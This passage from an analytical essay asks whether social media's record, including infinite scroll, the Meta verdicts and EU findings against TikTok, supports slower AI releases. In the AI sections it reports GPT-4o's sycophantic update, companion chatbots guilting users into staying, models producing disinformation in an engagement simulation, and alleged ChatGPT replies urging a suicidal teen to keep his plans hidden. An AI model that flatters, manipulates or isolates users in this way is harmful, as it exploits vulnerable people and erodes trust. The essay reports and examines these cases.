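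In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that switching users from a chronological feed to X's algorithm for seven weeks moved some of their opinions to the right. Switching others from the algorithm to a chronological feed did not move theirs to the left. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. If that is typical, Guess and colleagues may have found so little because they switched the algorithm off after it had already had its effect. A change that is easier to make than to undo is a modest version of what Harris and Raskin fear, but it falls far short of the breakdown of democracy.

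### Do the critics overrate the platforms?

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, thinks critics like Harris and Raskin do the industry's marketing for it. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), he called this "criti-hype", in which critics accept a company's inflated claims about its product and turn them into a warning. Social media companies tell advertisers that they can steer people's behaviour, and the critics then repeat this to the public with alarm. One of his examples was *The Social Dilemma*, the 2020 documentary in which both men appear.

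Raskin sometimes credits apps with more power than his evidence supports. He told NPR that a person opening Instagram is up against thousands of engineers who have learned from hundreds of millions of tests how to keep people there. The number of tests doesn't show how well the resulting techniques work. His figure of 200,000 lifetimes a day lost to infinite scroll is an even clearer example, because users would have to scroll for more than 24 hours a day to reach it.

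But Vinsel's charge doesn't discredit what Meta's staff wrote to one another, because they weren't writing to impress advertisers. Several witnesses in New Mexico described an internal report showing that Meta knew by 2018 that endless scroll, autoplay and some kinds of notification were "addictive-like". A 2020 presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent. These documents are good evidence that Meta knew of the risk and that its design choices affected time spent, but calling a feature addictive-like is not the same as measuring its effect on anyone's mental health. Lawyers also chose which documents the court saw.

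### The verdicts and what followed

Two juries found against the companies in March 2026. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and Google negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube and awarded $6 million for the harm to one young woman. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, as reported in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

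The New Mexico jury's $375 million penalty against Meta was for unfair trade practices. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used Meta's platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The jurors settled on 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each. A teenager could count towards that total without having been harmed, so the penalty does not measure damage to a whole population.

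Biedscheid then held a second trial without a jury, and on 6 August ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance. He found that its platforms were "a cause" of the state's youth mental health crisis. Under the New Mexico jury instruction he relied on, a cause "need not be the only explanation" and can work in combination with others, as long as it is a significant link to the harm. Something that caused 5% of the crisis might meet that standard, so a court can find a defendant responsible without knowing the size of the effect.

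A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for treatment and prevention, hide like counts from minors by default, and stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours. He also limited minors to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. That is three hours a day, so the limit would affect the heaviest users but not most teenagers. The most active 1% on Facebook would have to cut their time there by more than a third. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the changes, and Meta has said it will appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

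Biedscheid did not restrict infinite scroll, even though he agreed that it made the apps hard to put down and the US Surgeon General had recommended that year that companies eliminate it. He thought that an order changing how Meta presents posts might violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. The order would also bind Meta but not its competitors, and Raskin similarly says that no company can hold back alone. The judge concluded that rules for a whole industry have to come from legislators or the executive.

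Meta has since made the same complaint about its competitors. On 26 August it agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). It called on YouTube and TikTok to join it in setting time limits for teenagers (Holt, *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit*, 2026).

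On 6 February 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, partly because infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the finding "categorically false", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The maximum fine is 6% of global turnover, which could be around $11 billion for TikTok's parent company, ByteDance.

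In November the Commission turned to how TikTok ranks videos. It wants TikTok to give more weight to what users say they want and to stop using viewing time to choose videos (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). An official said the Commission was now "addressing a business model" (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). If Raskin is right about incentives, and Guess and colleagues are right about how ranking affects time spent, the demand about ranking matters more than the one about scrolling.

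TikTok disputes the November finding too, and the Commission has not made a final decision on either. The Commission doesn't have to prove how much harm the feed has done. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the law requires large platforms to assess the risks of their own designs and take reasonable steps to reduce them, and that the Commission argues TikTok did neither properly.

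## Whether the lesson carries over to AI

Even if social media did everything Harris and Raskin blame it for, slower releases could still be the wrong policy for AI. They think early release uses up the time society has to act, but OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, which means releasing systems early and often so that developers and society learn from real use. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), published two weeks before "The AI Dilemma", the company called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". Nobody can work out in a laboratory everything people will do with a model, so OpenAI thinks society needs early releases to learn what to act on. A series of modest releases also gives legislators and the public time to adjust while the stakes are fairly low, whereas a developer that held its work back for years would eventually surprise everyone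 with a much stronger system.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Models may improve quickly, but firms and hospitals take years or decades to reorganise their work around a new technology, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make a model safe before release, because harm often depends on context the model doesn't have. The same email might be marketing or phishing, so they would rely more on spam filters and less on the model. They favour a policy of resilience, in which society prepares to limit damage and recover from it, over restricting access to models. They think restrictions would be hard for governments to enforce and would leave power with a few companies.

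If they are right about the pace, entanglement will come slowly enough for people to correct mistakes along the way. That seems more likely for hospitals than for teenagers, who can start using a chatbot without any organisation having to change.

Reid Hoffman worries that delaying AI releases would deprive people of their benefits. In his conversation with Raskin, republished by the Center for Humane Technology, he said AI could put a medical assistant on every phone within months, reaching perhaps five billion people. Raskin agreed that medicine was almost all upside. But the obstacles Hoffman named were liability law and the cost of running the models, and faster releases would remove neither. Hoffman also compared AI to a vaccine that harms five people in a million and saves 5,000. The comparison is a good argument against demanding perfection, but regulators require vaccine manufacturers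 to run trials first, which is roughly what Harris and Raskin want for AI.

### Would testing have caught the harm?

Infinite scroll would probably have passed a test in 2006. In its essay, Humanized counted keeping readers on the site as a benefit, and Microsoft was pleased to find that people looked at more results. A tester would have seen a problem only by asking whether it was better for people to stay longer or look at more results. One commenter on Matt's post, pwb, did ask whether looking at more search results was "really the objective", and thought it wasn't.

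Thinking about incentives, as Raskin now recommends, might not have helped either. Another commenter, Mike, did think about them and wrongly expected the big search companies to avoid endless pages because they couldn't keep adding new advertisements and "would lose too much money". The harm Raskin describes also depended on smartphones and ranked feeds, which a trial of a 2006 news reader could not have included.

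Monitoring after wide adoption would have had a better chance, especially if platforms had kept some users on numbered pages for comparison. But the companies doing the monitoring would have counted extra time spent scrolling as success, so an outsider would have had to choose what to measure.

OpenAI repeated much of this in 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the chatbot began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company started withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well on the usual tests, and people in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and relied on the good results. The New York Times later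 reported, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), that people in the trial had been more likely to come back each day.

This episode supports iterative deployment, since the public noticed the fault within days and OpenAI could undo it. It also gives some support to the idea of a race to intimacy, because training a chatbot to win approval made it ingratiating. It gives weaker support to slower release, because OpenAI would still have approved the update after a longer trial judged by the same numbers, though listening to the testers would have stopped it.

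Claude Mythos Preview is a better case for slowing down, because Anthropic discovered its hacking ability in time to limit the first release. Raskin told Masters of Scale that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking, so a developer could easily have missed this ability. But testers can measure hacking in a laboratory by having a model attack a system and seeing whether it gets in, which is easier than measuring what months of conversation will do to a lonely teenager. Mythos therefore supports staged release for dangerous capabilities, but has no bearing on the race to intimacy.

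### Could one developer have held back?

If Raskin had dropped his idea in 2006, people would still have got infinite scroll, because Microsoft had already released it. His story therefore supports rules that bind everyone better than it supports relying on inventors' consciences. But far fewer companies can build a leading AI model than could write a scrolling web page, so one AI company's restraint might matter more.

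Anthropic provided a test by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.) Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks Anthropic waited.

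That estimate is a forecast, and it leaves out whatever the security work achieves in the meantime. Anthropic delayed training, whereas Harris and Raskin first asked for slower release. Still, the estimate fits the history of infinite scroll, where one person's refusal would have made little difference. Amodei's essay also proposes legislation for all the leading developers, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Raskin had already said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would slow down if enough others did.

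Mythos shows when acting alone can work. A company that is ahead can give defenders more time by holding a model back, but only until a competitor releases one as good. Nobody was far enough ahead with infinite scroll to gain time by holding it back.

### How alike are feeds and chatbots?

A social media feed has one purpose, set by its owner, while general-purpose models do whatever people ask of them. In the talk, Harris and Raskin said that this AI was "not even optimizing for anything particularly". Some of the dangers they listed, such as automated scams, blackmail and attacks on software, arise because people can misuse a model's abilities, so they would exist even if no company cared about engagement. Social media's history is a much better guide to the race to intimacy, where a company might gain by keeping people talking.

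Longer use benefits chatbot companies less clearly than it benefited Facebook. Advertisers pay for the extra minutes someone spends on a feed, while a subscriber who talks to a chatbot all evening uses more of the company's computing power and pays nothing more. Hoffman had a point when he said OpenAI did not yet have an engagement business model, but the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

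OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't judge success by time spent. It also added reminders to take a break during long sessions, which are a kind of stopping cue. But the New York Times reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT set staff a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Return visits are also a form of engagement, although people would come back to a useful product too.

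The evidence is stronger for companion apps. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 goodbyes that users sent to six popular apps. About two times in five, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In the researchers' experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. The user had supplied a stopping cue, and the product worked against it. One of the six apps did none of this, so companion apps don't have to be built that way.

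Raskin's evidence is a simulation called *Moloch's Bargain*, in which AI models competed for engagement on social media. As he describes it, the models gained about 8% in engagement while producing 188% more disinformation, even though they were told not to lie. The result is a reason not to train models for engagement, but it can't show how often companies do so.

His main human example is Adam Raine. Raskin told NPR that Adam was 18, but the *First Amended Complaint* in his parents' case against OpenAI says he was 16 when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. His parents say that by April he was having more than 300 chats a day with it. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find out what he was planning and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden and to make their conversation "the first place where someone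 actually sees you". Raskin loosely paraphrases this as the chatbot calling itself the only one who understands Adam.

The Raines allege that OpenAI cut safety testing short because of competition from Google and others. They also say that five days before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, the company dropped its rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm and told the model never to "change or quit the conversation". They say OpenAI then removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025.

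On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote in a post that its priority was making sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse" (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). In the same post, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI has since denied causing Adam's death and said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

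If the parents' allegations are right, this is the most serious evidence so far for the race to intimacy. It only partly supports slower releases. More testing might have exposed the problem with GPT-4o's launch instructions, but OpenAI made the February change after the product had been public for nine months, so a rule that applied only to new models would not have covered it.

Character.AI pursued intimacy more openly. Raskin quotes people there as saying, perhaps half joking, that they were not out to replace Google but "to replace your mom". Families sued over the deaths of minors who had used its companions, and in October 2026 the company announced its bankruptcy (Futurism, October 2026, "Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy"). The lawsuits fit Raskin's prediction about what companies would compete for. The bankruptcy doesn't support that prediction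 or the case for slower release. If anything, it suggests that the most intimate product doesn't always win. Character.AI said in December that a buyer had won the platform at auction and would keep it running, and that the sale included adult users' data.

AI products also differ in how easily a company can take them back. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update from everyone at once, which nobody could do with infinite scroll after other programmers had copied it. A model that people can download is more like infinite scroll, because its developer can't recall the copies. Users may object even when a company has full control. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some people protested that they had lost a friend, and within days it restored the old model for paying subscribers. This was a small-scale example of entanglement, and it developed within about fifteen months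 of GPT-4o's release.

Raskin's strongest reason for caution is the harm a mistake with AI could do. He gives humanity a C minus for its handling of the industrial revolution, which brought child labour, lead poisoning and lasting chemical pollution, but people survived it. He thinks a C minus with AI would amount to an F. If one mistake could be that bad, society could not rely on learning from its mistakes. This argument would hold even if social media feeds had been harmless.

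### Checking the talk's claims

Harris and Raskin supported that fear with the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. The claim comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which had 738 respondents, 17% of the researchers invited. AI Impacts asked only some of them how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%. Harris and Raskin left out disempowerment, which could include futures in which everyone survives.

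Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of technology coverage, called the claim false in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She reported that 162 people had answered the question, and cited a count by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell that 81 of them gave 10% or more. The question's wording is a bigger problem than the small sample, since a random sample of 162 would normally get the share right to within about eight percentage points. Another group answered a broader question about extinction or disempowerment from AI for any reason, and its median answer was 5%, even though a broader risk can't be less likely than one of its parts. AI Impacts acknowledged that the difference might be noise.

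When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the median was again 10% for the question about losing control and 5% for the broader one. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that researchers who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, so people already worried about AI can't account for the result. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Comparing respondents doesn't answer his objection, since the wording could influence people who had never considered the question.

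For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers in mid-2024, without suggesting answers, to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 10% misuse. Of the 4,260 people in the survey, 87% thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud.

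Estimates also depend on how fast people expect AI to improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Hoffman dismissed a 60% chance of extinction, which he associated with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20%. So serious concern is common among people who know the field. But Harris and Raskin's comparison with aeroplane engineers makes the estimates seem more reliable than they are, since engineers, unlike AI forecasters, can draw on records of past crashes.

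Harris and Raskin were also wrong to say in the talk that models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry". Soon afterwards, Senator Chris Murphy tweeted that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself advanced chemistry. Mitchell replied that every sentence of his tweet was incorrect. She explained in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* that ChatGPT doesn't decide to learn anything, and that its training data contained plenty of text about chemistry. Her criticism applies equally to the talk's wording, but it doesn't refute the more important point that a company can release a model without knowing what it can do. Mythos's unplanned skill at hacking is better evidence for that than the chemistry claim was.

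The prediction that 2024 would be "the last human election" has held up worst. Harris and Raskin meant that people would still run for office, but the side with more computing power would win, partly by using bots that befriended voters over several years. Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) found that half of the deepfakes it examined from that year's elections were not meant to deceive anyone, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI.

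Persuasion by chatbot is a more realistic danger. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The version supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. But these people had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a campaign would first have to get its opponent's voters to talk to its chatbot.
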